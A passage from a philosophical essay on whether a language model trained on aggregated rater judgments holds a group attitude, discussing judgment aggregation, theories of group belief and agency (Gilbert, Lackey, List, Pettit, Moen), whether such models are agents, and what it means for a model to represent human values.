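A corporate attitude requires a group agent, and nobody has yet shown that the raters and the model form one. List suggests that procedures that break propositionwise supervenience, such as the premise-driven one, may produce "potential corporate attitudes" rather than aggregate attitudes. These are attitudes the group could rationally endorse if it were an agent, which may seem to narrow the gap between the model's output and a corporate attitude.

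"Blameworthy" is only a potential ruling. If Amira, Ben and Chloe formed a tribunal and agreed to be bound by their majority findings on harm, justification and foreseeable risk, it would be the tribunal's ruling, but they have not done so.

List's remark also fits some models much better than others. A premise-driven procedure overrides the votes on the conclusion to keep the collective verdicts consistent. The reward model that penalised honesty overrode its raters without becoming more consistent. The remark fits even less well for a chatbot that outputs "not blameworthy" when a user asks directly and "blameworthy" when the user asks it to reason step by step, since no group could act on both answers. It fits better for the models that Betz and Richardson trained on the models' own reasoning, because those models gave up some popular beliefs and became more consistent. However, there was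 still no group that might have acted on the result.

We also can't infer a group agent from setwise supervenience. List and Pettit argue that rational groups need it, but other things may have it too. Even for real group agents, *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that List and Pettit are wrong to infer from setwise supervenience that facts about the group don't readily reduce to facts about individuals. The blame example gives this criticism some support, because anyone who knows the rule and the raters' nine votes on the conditions can work out the collective verdict.

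### Can a group believe what none of its members believes?

Philosophers have other accounts of group belief, and Pettigrew argues that no single account is right for every purpose. On several of these accounts, a group can believe something that all its members reject, but only under certain conditions.

Anthony Quinton argued in 1975 that ascribing a belief to a group is an indirect way of ascribing it to its members. If we say that the industrial working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions, we mean that all or most industrial workers are. On this *summative* view, Amira, Ben and Chloe don't collectively believe that the employee is blameworthy. The paper *Group Belief* defends a weaker version, on which a group believes something only if at least one member does. This version also rules out the collective belief, because none of the three thinks the employee is blameworthy.

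The summative view is more permissive about whole sets of judgments. In the version of the case with two conditions for blame, most raters judge that the first condition is met, most judge that the second is met, and most reject blame. Quinton's view implies that the group holds all three beliefs, although together they contradict a principle that every rater accepts.

Margaret Gilbert rejects the summative view. In *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*, Gilbert and Pilchman give an example in which Joe says "Lovely day!" to be pleasant, and Karen agrees for the same reason. When Fred grumbles about the weather, Karen replies, "We think it's a lovely day!" Her statement seems right whatever she and Joe privately think of the weather.

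Gilbert explains this as a *joint commitment* between Joe and Karen. People make one when they all openly express their readiness to commit them all together. Joe and Karen commit themselves to act, as far as possible, like a single person who believes that it is a lovely day. Usually nobody can cancel the commitment alone. Each member owes it to the others to keep the commitment, and the others may rebuke anyone who flatly contradicts the shared view, though a member can still express personal doubt.

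Suppose that Amira, Ben and Chloe meet, look at their votes on the three conditions, and agree to let "blameworthy" stand as their view. On Gilbert's account, they now collectively believe that the employee is blameworthy, although each of them privately rejects this. If they had cast the same votes separately and a developer had combined them, they would have no collective belief, because they would not have committed themselves to anything. Amira and Ben would then have no standing to rebuke Chloe if she told a friend that the employee did nothing wrong.

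Gilbert and Pilchman also describe joint commitments that authorise someone else. Members of a group may jointly commit themselves to whatever their leader says in a certain setting, and so come to share a collective belief without knowing what it is. Raters could in principle authorise a model in this way, but ordinary annotation work doesn't seem to involve this. A rater who takes a job agrees with the developer to label some examples, and makes no agreement with other raters to stand by whatever the model later outputs.

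Some critics accept Gilbert's description but say that it describes *acceptance* rather than belief. Accepting a claim, in this sense, means adopting a policy of using it as a premise, whether or not it feels true. Gilbert and Pilchman reply that only the agent who accepts something can decide to accept it. Six strangers on a train who agree that the compartment is stuffy become a group only by agreeing, so no group existed beforehand to make the decision. If the critics are right, though, the raters who met would merely have accepted "blameworthy" for the group's purposes, and still nobody would believe the verdict.

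### Lying, and who controls the rule

Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's account makes it too easy for a group to avoid lying. In *Group belief*, a blog post for Oxford University Press, she describes a slightly fictionalised version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the board members know that smoking is dangerous, but for financial reasons they jointly accept that it isn't, and the company advertises this view. If joint acceptance were enough for belief, the company would believe its own advertisements and wouldn't be lying. Similarly, if the employee's company bribed Amira, Ben and Chloe to adopt "blameworthy" as their joint view, and they reported it to a court, most people would say that they lied.

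Lackey brings the same objection against an account associated with Philip Pettit, which comes closest to supporting the verdict of blame. As Pettigrew presents it, a group believes a conclusion if (1) the members have common knowledge that the conclusion is true exactly when certain premises are, (2) each member believes the conclusion if and only if they believe all the premises, and (3) a majority believes each premise. Lackey imagines a tobacco company with three board members. Each is convinced that smoking causes a different one of three diseases (lung cancer, emphysema or heart disease) and doesn't cause the other two. A majority denies each link, so Pettit's account implies that the company believes smoking is safe, although every board member thinks it is dangerous. Lackey would call the company a liar if it said that smoking was safe.

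Pettigrew thinks the answer depends on how sure the members are. He changes the board into a public health committee whose members must be more than 95% sure that smoking is safe before they believe it. Each member is 99% sure that smoking doesn't cause two of three diseases and 93% sure that it doesn't cause the third, which differs from member to member. None of them believes that smoking is safe, because none can be more than 93% sure of it. Averaging their estimates makes the committee 97% sure about each disease. It may then be more than 95% sure that smoking is safe, depending on how the risks are related, but if they are independent, it is only about 91% sure. The committee might therefore believe that smoking is safe, but votes on the three diseases can't settle whether it does, because they don't record how sure each member is. Yes-or-no labels have the same weakness. "Blameworthy"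 is easier to defend as the raters' collective view if each rater only narrowly rejected one condition than if each was certain that it was false.

Dunn's review of Lackey's book *The Epistemology of Groups* offers a different defence of premise-based belief. Lackey argues that a group could switch between aggregation rules until it got the belief it wanted. Dunn replies that a group's charter may fix the rule, and then the members can't choose their collective beliefs at will. This is a good reply for a committee bound by its charter. Raters can't choose the rule either, but the developer can. Lackey's worry about manipulation therefore applies to the developer, who can get either verdict from the same three people by deciding whether to derive blame from the conditions or ask about it directly.

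On Lackey's account, a group believes something when a significant percentage of its *operative members* (such as a company's board) believe it and their grounds, taken together, aren't substantively incoherent. The verdict of blame fails the first condition. "Not blameworthy" seems to meet both, assuming the raters count as a group. All three believe it, and their grounds (that the risk was unforeseeable, that the disclosure was justified and that the harm was minor) could all be true together.

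The condition about grounds is controversial. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, imagines a group opposed to a vaccine. Half its members think the manufacturer faked the evidence that the vaccine prevents a serious disease, and the other half think the disease isn't serious. Nagel suggests that the group may still believe the vaccine doesn't prevent serious illness, and that its clashing grounds are a reason to call the belief irrational. If Lackey is right, a developer who collects only labels can't tell whether a verdict is a group belief, even when it is unanimous, because labels don't include the raters' reasons.

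Shokri proposes a compromise in which a group believes something if enough of its members believe it *given considerations that belong to the group*, and believe that most of the others do too. After seeing their votes, Amira, Ben and Chloe could each think, "Given how we voted on the conditions, she is blameworthy," and still privately disagree. Shokri's account resembles procedural endorsement, but it also requires the raters to know about the group and its other members.

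None of these accounts attributes the verdict about blame to the raters as a group if they work separately and never learn the results. Quinton and Lackey require members who believe the verdict, Gilbert requires a joint commitment, and Shokri requires beliefs about what other members think. Even Pettit's account requires the raters to have common knowledge of the principle that links the conditions to blame. Each rater accepts that principle but can't tell from this alone that the others do.

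### The model's own attitude, or nobody's

If the verdict doesn't belong to the raters, it might belong to the model. Nagel suggests that Google knows where she had dinner at a conference, because it tracked her route and changed its later recommendations, although probably no employee has any belief about her dinner. She considers whether Google's algorithms may count as operative members of the company, or whether people may have created a new kind of agent. Under the first explanation, the verdict of blame would have a holder inside a group, but that group would be the developer's company, not the raters. Under the second, the holder would be the model itself.

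Some philosophers would reject both explanations. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that a language model's outputs have no meaning, although people can use them to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge. On this view, "she is blameworthy" is a string of words that readers interpret but that expresses nobody's attitude. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen held that to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true. He denied that organisations have beliefs, and his definition would exclude any model that has no feelings. Gilbert and Pilchman answer that Cohen based his definition on individual people and that we shouldn't assume it fits groups, and we could say the same about models.

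Wilder's *Do LLMs have beliefs* proposes a more practical standard, under which it makes sense to attribute beliefs to a system if its behaviour is coherent enough for us to infer what it will try to do. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* instead proposes conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) traces such disputes to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so no experiment is likely to satisfy everyone.

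For those who accept a standard like Wilder's, experiments could help settle whether the model believes a particular verdict. A researcher could ask the model about the employee directly, ask again with step-by-step reasoning, and then request a reference for her next job. If the model calls her "blameworthy" in one answer but not the next, there is little reason to attribute the belief to it. If the verdict persists, shapes the reference, and changes when the user supplies a good excuse, there is much more reason to call it the model's own.

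The researcher would also have to find out whether the model's verdict is about the employee or about the raters, since a model trained on raters' answers may output "blameworthy" as a forecast of what raters would say. One test is to tell the model that the raters received a false account of what happened to the driver. That is a reason to reconsider whether the employee is to blame, but not to change a forecast of how the raters voted. If the model's answer stays the same, it is probably only a forecast, which can be accurate even if nobody, including the model, blames the employee.

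## Is the model a group agent with the raters as its members?

A court's ruling belongs to the court, even if no single judge agrees with all of it. The verdict that the employee is blameworthy could belong to a group in the same way if the model were a group agent with Amira, Ben and Chloe as its members. This would require the model to be an agent and the raters to be parts of it. There is a reasonable case that some language models are agents. The case that raters are parts of them is much weaker, and it doesn't get stronger as the models become more capable.

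### What an agent has to do

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions for being an intentional agent. The agent must have representational states, which encode its beliefs about how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It must also be able to act on its surroundings to pursue its goals in line with its beliefs. A person who wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen and goes to get it meets all three. The conditions don't require a brain or feelings, so a dog, a robot or a company could meet them too.

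On a loose reading, things that nobody regards as agents would also meet these conditions. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, as if that were its goal. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, excludes it by requiring an agent to pursue its goals in significantly different circumstances and to adjust its behaviour to each. He thinks a very simple robot could meet this requirement. Its only goal might be to stand fallen objects upright on a table, but it would have to detect each bottle or cup and adapt its movements to the object's size, shape and distance.

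Some groups fail this test. Pettit imagines strangers on a beach who form a chain into the water to save a child. They share a goal and act together. But the group has no procedure for making new plans, so if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead, we can only guess what those individuals would have come up with. A company or a church has such a procedure and can keep using it when its personnel change.

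Pettit also requires that an agent's flexible behaviour come from its own beliefs and goals, and that those change as it takes in new information. This excludes two imaginary systems from the philosophy of mind. One is a marionette that responds sensibly to everything around it, but only because a puppeteer is pulling the strings. The other is a look-up table that contains a ready-made response to every possible situation, so nothing in it ever has to form a belief or work out a plan.

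### Are group agents real?

List argues that when people say Microsoft intends to raise its profits, this is sometimes literally true and not just shorthand for what its managers intend. His first premise is that we can't make sense of what some organised groups do unless we treat them as agents. Economists model firms as rational actors, for example, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as strategic players during the Cold War. His second premise is that if we can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional reason to believe that it has that property. We believe in electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason. List concludes that we have a provisional reason to believe that these groups are agents.

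The argument covers only groups whose behaviour we can't explain in any other way. List excludes pedestrians who happen to be on a street. He also excludes workers on strike, because he thinks we can explain a strike by what the individual workers want and do. The raters seem to be like the pedestrians. To explain why two of the three said the harm was serious, we only need to know what Amira, Ben and Chloe each thought.

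In *Eliminating Group Agency*, Moen (2021) rejects List's first premise even for committees. In his example, three people must decide whether to grant tenure to a junior academic, and they agree that only someone who is both a good researcher and a good teacher should get it. Member A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks she is only a good researcher, and C thinks she is only a good teacher. The committee votes on each condition and derives its decision from the results. If everyone votes honestly, both conditions pass and the candidate gets tenure, although B and C oppose it.

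But B can anticipate this. If he cares most about the final decision, he can vote that the candidate is a poor researcher. C honestly thinks so too, so the condition fails and the candidate doesn't get tenure. C could have produced the same result by voting against her teaching. Moen shows that a direct vote on tenure would also have gone against her if the members cared most about the decision. If they cared most about the reasons, B and C would have voted honestly on the conditions, or dishonestly for tenure in a direct vote, and she would have got it either way. The outcome therefore depends on what the members care about, and voting on the conditions, which was supposed to give the committee a mind of its own, makes no difference.

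If B and C both vote strategically, the committee officially finds that the candidate is a poor researcher and a poor teacher, although a majority believes the opposite on each point. Moen argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that such findings undermine the attempt to treat a group as a rational agent, because we expect an agent's beliefs to respond to the evidence. An observer who knew the evidence about the candidate but ignored the members' motives would fail to predict the committee's findings.

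Moen's voters know how their colleagues will vote, which is realistic for a committee of three but much less so for a large company. His argument also works best against the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account, on which anything is an agent if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has rational beliefs and goals. List treats successful prediction as evidence of agency but doesn't think agency consists in it. On his view, a group that is occasionally unpredictable might still be an agent, just as a person might.

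In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) replies to three versions of the charge that group agents are fictions. Some critics think talk of a group's beliefs is a metaphor. Others think the agency really belongs to particular individuals, such as a ruler who speaks for the group. A third set accepts that it can be useful to model a state or a company as an agent, but thinks a complete theory could do without such models.

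Pettit's main reply relies on the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other. No agent could act on contradictory views, so the members have to do more than adopt the majority's view on every question. They might take a provisional vote on each question, check whether it fits with the earlier votes, and if it doesn't, discuss which vote to give up. Pettit calls the result a *constructed voice*, because the members have built a position that the votes alone didn't settle. Moen answers that this discussion is just bargaining between individuals. Pettit accepts that members stay in charge of their group but doesn't see why that should count against its being an agent.

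List and Moen disagree partly about the meaning of the claim that we can't do without group agents. If it means that nobody could in practice predict what a large company will do by studying every employee, List's first premise is very plausible. If it means that a group's behavior can't be explained in terms of individuals even in principle, Moen has the better argument, at least for small committees.

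One can also accept the discursive dilemma and deny that it gives groups minds of their own. In 1949 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that gave residents of Washington, D.C. wider access to the federal courts. Three justices relied on one constitutional argument and two relied on another, and a majority of the court rejected each argument. Justice Felix Frankfurter complained in his dissent that conflicting minorities had combined to produce the result. The decision was still clear, because anyone could count the votes and apply the court's voting rule. A critic of List and Pettit can say that a group's position is just the result of applying its rule to its members' votes. On this view, if the rule sometimes gives an irrational result, then the group is sometimes irrational, and there is no need to suppose that it has a separate, rational mind.

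The question is still open. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) calls List's account the most systematic recent defence of collective agency, but describes collective agency as less secure than individual human agency. Some critics accept that groups have *aggregated* agency, which is just their members' agency taken together, but deny that they have *conglomerated* agency, which would belong to the group itself.

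None of these positions gives much support to the claim that the model is a group agent with the raters as its members. If Moen is right, there are no group agents, so the model can't be one. Pettit holds that there are group agents, but according to *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023), even he accepts that we speak metaphorically when we say what the electorate or the bond market thinks. A pool of raters who have never met is more like an electorate than a committee.

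Moen's objection also works differently for raters. Most raters have little reason to vote strategically, because they don't know how others voted and the model's verdicts won't affect them. But Moen also argues in the same paper that people can control a group's decisions by choosing which questions it votes on. The developer has this power over the raters, so anyone who explains the verdict of blame in terms of individuals has to include the developer's choices.

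### Is the model an agent?

Delphi takes in a description of a situation and returns a label. It may well have representational states of some kind, but it is hard to identify a goal. Training pushed its outputs towards the annotators' answers, but the finished model doesn't check whether its labels match anyone's opinion, and it does nothing further if a user ignores them. Pettit's robot, by contrast, would pick the bottle up again if it fell over. Treating Delphi as an agent doesn't help us predict its behaviour either. We can guess what it will output about killing a bear by asking what its annotators might have written, without asking what Delphi wants.

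The same goes for a reward model. Its scores can change a chatbot's behaviour a great deal, but only because a developer built a training procedure that uses them.

A language model is easier to see as an agent when it can use tools. Suppose the employee's company asks an AI assistant to write a reference for her. The assistant searches the personnel files, finds that one is missing, and emails the archive for a copy. When no reply comes, it finds the same document in a shared folder. It then writes the reference, and shortens it when the online form rejects it as too long. The assistant keeps track of what it has found, works towards a finished reference, and changes its plan when something goes wrong, so it appears to meet List's three conditions, at least during the task. It also has a stronger claim to agency than the strangers on the beach, because it could have planned a different task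 in the same way.

List distinguishes systems by how freely they operate. He suggests that some systems with limited capacities, a class that includes robotic floor cleaners and pre-programmed factory robots, may be best seen as advanced tools. He is concerned instead with systems such as driverless cars, which make decisions with serious consequences in places that nobody fully controls.

Some researchers have looked for signs of agency in what models prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports experiments in which language models compared different states of the world. Larger models expressed their preferences more decisively and gave more consistent answers when the researchers varied the same comparison. They also had fewer circular preferences. Finally, the researchers tested how well a single scale of values could account for each model's choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which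 gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, so that

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μ_*x* − μ_*y*)/√(σ_*x*² + σ_*y*²)).

The fit was better for larger models, and the researchers conclude that these models' choices look more like those of an agent with well-defined goals.

These results make it harder to dismiss a model's preferences as noise, but they don't establish that the model is an agent. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its preferences can't be circular, yet it doesn't pursue anything. People sometimes do have circular preferences and are still agents. The evidence for agency would be stronger if the values inferred from a model's answers also predicted what it did with its tools when nobody was asking about its preferences.

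*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which builds on the same method, still describes the debate over whether AI systems have values as open. It also cites studies in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by altering its internal representations. These studies are more directly relevant to List's conditions because they suggest that states inside the model guide its behaviour.

The strongest denial that language models are agents comes from philosophers who start from living things. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, argue that a language model fails three conditions for *autonomous* agency:

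- **Individuality.** An agent is a product of its own activity. An animal has to keep finding food to stay alive, but a language model doesn't depend on its conversations in this way, and they don't directly affect it.
- **Normativity.** An agent generates its own norms or goals. A language model gets its goals from developers and users.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** An agent is the source of its dealings with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros think that language models partly fail this condition.

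They describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", which can hold a real conversation with a person but has no purposes of its own.

Tools weaken the third objection, because an assistant that works through a long task after one instruction starts many exchanges with other people and systems. They make little difference to the other two, because the assistant still doesn't have to keep itself in existence and its goal came from someone else.

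How much this matters depends on whether an agent has to create its own goals. List and Pettit don't require it, since the robot they count as an agent got its goal of standing bottles upright from its builder. Most employees also spend the day on goals that someone else set, although they have others of their own. Current language models seem to lack the more demanding kind of agency that Barandiaran and Almendros have described, but they may still have the simpler kind.

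The raters do no better on the demanding conditions for group agency. In *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, Lewis-Martin (2022) examines the requirement of individuality, or what makes a group an individual that can act at all. A company meets this requirement fairly well, because its sales pay the staff who keep it running and its board can change its aims. The pool of raters, by contrast, exists because a developer recruited them, and it disappears when the developer stops recruiting.

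### Would the raters count as members?

Suppose the AI assistant is an agent and calls the employee blameworthy in her reference. Amira, Ben and Chloe might be members of that agent, or they might only be among its causes. Which they are depends on what members of a group agent do that other contributors don't.

According to Pettit, members must *acquiesce* in the group, which means intentionally going along with the part it gives them and the parts it gives others. They need to do so only in a weak sense of "intentionally". Someone who climbs dangerous mountains, knowing that she is putting her health at risk, risks it intentionally in this sense, even though she would rather not. A worker can likewise sustain a company intentionally while caring only about the wage, even if she took the job because the alternative was starvation. Pettit therefore wouldn't exclude raters for being poorly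 paid or bored. But he would hardly call people members unless they at least foresaw that their work would contribute to what the group does.

Many raters could not have foreseen this. Hendrycks and colleagues took some of their labels from Reddit users, who were voting on strangers' quarrels and had no reason to think they were helping to build a model. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb for Social Chemistry, a dataset that Delphi's builders later reused. People hired to rank a chatbot's replies usually do know that they are helping to train it, so they could pass this test. But passing it isn't enough to make them members, just as a steel supplier doesn't become part of a car company by knowing that the company will use its steel.

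Members can also act in the group's name, as a judge does when announcing a court's ruling. According to List, people can share responsibility for a group agent's actions by carrying them out, as a manager does, by authorising them, as a director or shareholder does, or by designing the organisation, as a founder does. He identifies matching roles for AI systems, where the operator carries out actions, the owner or regulator authorises them, and the manufacturer or programmer designs the system. List meant these roles as a guide to responsibility, but they also show how little of a member's work a rater does, since the rater doesn't operate the model and has no authority over how others use it.

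A rater comes closest to the designer's role, since the labels affect how the model turns out. But people who answer a survey about a new car also affect its design, and we don't call them its designers. The people who write the raters' instructions fit that role much better. The InstructGPT researchers, for example, said they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

The power to revise the group's judgments matters even more. In the two-condition version of the blame case, the majority verdicts contradict one another. If the three raters were a committee that used Pettit's procedure of provisional votes, they would notice the contradiction when they voted on blame. They would then have to decide together whether to give up one of their findings or accept that the employee was to blame. The resulting judgment would be one they had made as a group, even if most of them privately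 disagreed with it.

Raters never get to this stage. They usually don't see one another's answers, and the developer or the training process settles any conflict. Even in Betz and Richardson's experiment, where models removed many of their own contradictions through further training, the simulated authors had no say in which beliefs the models gave up.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how a group becomes an agent. Pettit holds that a set of people becomes a group agent when it undertakes to reason as a collective, but it seems that only something that is already an agent could undertake this. A committee may be able to solve the puzzle, because each member can agree to a procedure before the committee has a view about anything. The puzzle doesn't arise for the raters, because none of them has tried to turn the pool into a group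 that reasons together, and the developer who combined their answers wasn't acting on their behalf.

Finally, a group's position should respond when its members change their minds. If two judges come to see a legal question differently, their court will rule differently the next time it arises. Ben, Amira and Chloe might all decide tomorrow that they were wrong about the epilepsy case, but a model that has finished training will go on giving the same answer. List draws a similar contrast, seeing no reason to think that any humans' attitudes determine those of an AI system, although humans may have influenced them.

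Another difference is that we learn a court's position by counting the judges' votes and applying the court's rule, whereas we learn a model's output by giving it a question, without having to consult the raters. We might not be able to predict that output from the raters' answers, since training can produce verdicts that none of them gave.

The raters could try to close this gap by authorising the model to speak for them. Pettit takes from Thomas Hobbes the idea that a group can form around a spokesperson. Unlike someone who merely reports what a group thinks, an authorised spokesperson can't get the group's view wrong, because the group has agreed that its view is whatever the spokesperson says. If developers present a model's verdicts as evidence of what raters think, those verdicts are only reports, and they are sometimes mistaken. The model would be a spokesperson only if the raters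 had agreed to stand by its answers. Even then, Pettit notes that when everyone follows a single dictator, it may be more accurate to say there is one agent with many helpers. Authorising the model might therefore give it more power without making its verdicts any more the raters' own.

### Retraining and departed founders

One reply is that only timing separates the raters from the model. If the developer collected new verdicts every day and retrained the model every night, the model would respond to its raters at least as quickly as a court responds to its judges. If Ben, Chloe and Amira changed their minds about the employee on Monday, the model would give a different answer on Tuesday.

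Frequent retraining would make the model a better guide to what raters currently think, but it wouldn't by itself make them members of a group agent. A supermarket may adjust its stock every night based on the day's sales, but its customers aren't members of the company. They affect what it stocks but can't decide how it uses their sales data, just as raters can't decide how the developer uses their verdicts. The developer could drop half of the raters tomorrow, or start deriving blame from a different set of conditions.

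Retraining might be part of an arrangement that did make the raters members of a group, such as a standing council that governs the model. They would then know what their work was for and could correct the model when it went wrong. But if they formed a group agent, that agent would be the council, perhaps together with the model. The model alone would still not be a group, just as a court's computer system is not a group of judges.

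A defender of the raters might instead compare them to the founders of an institution that no longer depends on them. The US Supreme Court still exists, though every member of the court of 1790 is dead. Pettit also insists that a group agent can survive changes of personnel.

But the court has survived because new judges replaced the old ones. If nobody had replaced them, the building and the old rulings might have remained, but there would be no court to make new ones. The model can keep working after the raters leave even if nobody replaces them, which is a reason to think that it never depended on having members. Comparing the raters to founders also overstates their role, because founders decide what an institution is for and how it will reach decisions, and here the developer decided both.

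Pettit accepts that a beehive acts like a single agent, although no bee understands or agrees to what the hive is doing. Raters might also form a group agent without knowing it. Pettit assumes that humans can't, because we regard what we do for a group as our own action, for which others can hold us responsible. Even if people do sometimes take part in a group agent unwittingly, the raters would be a poor example. A hive survives only as long as its bees keep defending it and finding food, whereas a model can go on giving verdicts for years after its last rater has stopped work.

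### Four ways to describe the model

There are at least four things that a model trained on pooled verdicts might be:

| Description | What would make it true | A good example |
|---|---|---|
| A summary or tool | It estimates what raters would say, or helps a user, without goals of its own | Delphi |
| An artificial agent shaped by raters | It pursues goals in changing circumstances, and raters are among the causes of how it does so | A language model that prepares a reference using files and email |
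| A group agent composed of raters | The raters knowingly take part, act for the group and can revise its verdicts | None so far; the imagined council comes closest |
| An instrument of the developing company | The company decides what the model is for and can change or withdraw it | Most commercial chatbots |

List's comparison between AI and groups does not show that the model is a group agent composed of its raters. He suggests that we can view group agents as a special case of AI. A company processes information and makes decisions much as a computer does, but its "hardware" consists of people instead of electronics. If so, every group agent is an AI system, but it doesn't follow that every AI system is a group agent.

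List also observes that groups and AI systems both combine inputs from different sources and need to keep their beliefs consistent. A driverless car does this with its cameras and other sensors, but its cameras aren't members of it. Similarly, the raters don't become members of the model just by supplying some of its inputs, even though they are agents. They would also have to stand in the right relation to the model, and the usual ways of collecting labels don't create that relation.

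The other descriptions can overlap. An employee is an agent who may also be carrying out a company's policy, and the same could be true of an AI assistant. A company's board, managers and engineers can meet the tests that the raters fail. They know what the model is for, act in the company's name, and can change the model when they change their minds. If there is a group agent behind a commercial model, the company is the obvious candidate. Someone like Moen, who doesn't believe in group agents, could point instead to the individuals who run the company.

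Pettit's account of commitment gives another reason to look to the company for a group agent. A person who misdescribes her own intention can say afterwards that she misread her own mind. A group can't use this excuse, because what it says through its authorised voice settles what it thinks. It can also pledge to do something, and so give up the excuse that it later changed its mind. A developer could pledge that its assistant will never describe a former employee as blameworthy in a reference. The developer could then change the model to keep the promise, and the employee could complain if the developer broke it. Amira, Ben and Chloe can't make such a promise together, because they have no collective voice and no control over the model. The assistant might output the words of a promise, but the company could replace the assistant the next day with a version that doesn't keep that promise.

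The company need not believe everything its model outputs, just as a thermometer maker need not have an opinion about the temperature of every room that contains one. A model's verdict becomes a company's own position only in some circumstances, such as when the company has authorised the model to make decisions in its name. If the employee's firm had its assistant decide disciplinary cases, "blameworthy" would be the firm's finding, and she could appeal to the firm against it. But if a user typed in the same facts out of curiosity, the model's answer wouldn't commit the developer or the raters to anything.

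## When does such a model represent human values?

Suppose a developer advertises its model as representing human values, and the model calls the employee who revealed her colleague's epilepsy blameworthy. Amira, Ben and Chloe all reject that verdict, and they don't form a group agent that accepts it. The advertisement could still be true, because "represent" has at least four senses here:

- **Describing opinion.** The model shows how opinion divides among people, as a poll does.
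- **Resembling someone.** The model's judgment set is the same as some person's, or close to it.
- **Giving evidence of what is right.** The model's verdicts are likely to be correct because many people's judgments went into them.
- **Speaking with authority.** The model answers on behalf of people who have given it the standing to do so, as a lawyer speaks for a client.

A model can represent human values in one sense but not in another. For example, an accurate poll has no authority to make laws, while a member of parliament can have that authority without resembling a typical voter.

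### Describing people and resembling them

A model that describes raters by reporting their vote shares can be accurate even if no rater holds the set of views those shares express. A single verdict that no rater holds is a more serious problem. If all three raters reject blame, a model that outputs "most people would blame her" is wrong about their views.

An unheld set matters most to a claim that the model resembles its raters, because it rules out an exact match with any of them. A single unheld verdict does too. But the model may still differ only slightly from the nearest rater. In the example of the crowd that votes on 20 posts, every voter shares 19 of the model's 20 verdicts.

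### What the raters are there to do

Which sense a developer can claim depends partly on how it chose its raters and what it asked them. Coyne argues that developers rarely explain what the raters' judgments are for, and describes three possible roles. Raters may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide. They may supply *evidence*, either about some fact or about what a community believes. Or they may exercise *authority*, which means that their answers give the developer a reason to act because of who the raters are, even if the developer disagrees. Each role calls for different raters and a different way to combine their answers:

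| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who tend to judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | A single label is usually enough, because disagreement is noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, is this reply harmful? | A single label may be enough |
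| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Keep the vote shares |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to give this reply? | By whatever rule is fair; majority rule is one starting point |

InstructGPT is a clear example of extension. Coyne reports that OpenAI tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That is a sensible way to find people who will judge as the researchers would, but the raters' own opinions then don't count. If the designers would blame the employee and the three raters wouldn't, the designers can overrule them. The resulting model may judge much as its designers do, but we can't claim that it represents its raters.

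The same filter would ruin a claim to authority, because a company can't say it let the public decide if it first removed the people who disagreed with it. Coyne also thinks developers who rely on raters' authority shouldn't check the raters' work by how often they agree with one another. This seems right, since a parliament isn't faulty just because its members vote differently.

Coyne mainly worries that a developer may advertise its raters as independent while keeping control of the result. Coyne compares this to "agency laundering", because responsibility for any harm then appears to pass to the raters although the developer still has most of it. Suppose a developer derives blame from the raters' votes on the three conditions, then tells the employee that the public found her blameworthy. The raters actually rejected that verdict, and the developer's choice of procedure produced it.

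### Why many raters may be more reliable than one

The best-known reason to treat pooled verdicts as evidence is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a question has a correct answer, and three raters each have a 60% chance of finding it, independently of one another. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. With *p* for each rater's chance, the probability is

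*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648.

The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any of its members. With 101 such raters, the figure is about 98%, and it approaches 100% as the group grows.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Each rater must be right more often than not. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three is right just 35.2% of the time, and adding more raters lowers that figure further. The raters must also make their mistakes independently. If they all take their opinions from the same newspaper columnist, a thousand raters are no more reliable than the columnist. Raters who grew up with the same prejudice, such as the hostility towards Roma people in parts of Europe, may all make the same mistake, and their large majority would make it look well supported.

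If raters make mistakes independently and are right more often than not, we should expect a reliable model to give a set of verdicts that no rater holds. Suppose 101 such raters, each right 60% of the time, answer 50 unrelated questions. A typical rater gets about 30 right, while the majority gets about 49. No rater is that accurate, so no rater's answers all match the majority's. If some of the verdicts contradict one another, at least one must be wrong, but most could still be correct.

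### Can a verdict that everyone rejects be right?

If the raters vote directly on blame and all of them reject it, the theorem implies that their votes are evidence against blame. With three raters who are each right 60% of the time, and no other evidence either way, there is a 23% chance that the employee is blameworthy.

The answer may change if the developer derives blame from votes on the conditions for blame. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic Answers to Complex Questions*, used Condorcet's theorem to compare premise-driven and conclusion-driven procedures. They found that the premise-driven procedure is always better if the aim is to get both the conditions and the conclusion right. If only the conclusion matters, it is still better in most cases.

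Applying their comparison to the case with two conditions shows why. These are the chances of a correct verdict on blame, if each condition is as likely to hold as not and the raters judge each one independently:

| Raters | Each rater's reliability on each condition | Premise-driven | Conclusion-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 71% | 73% |
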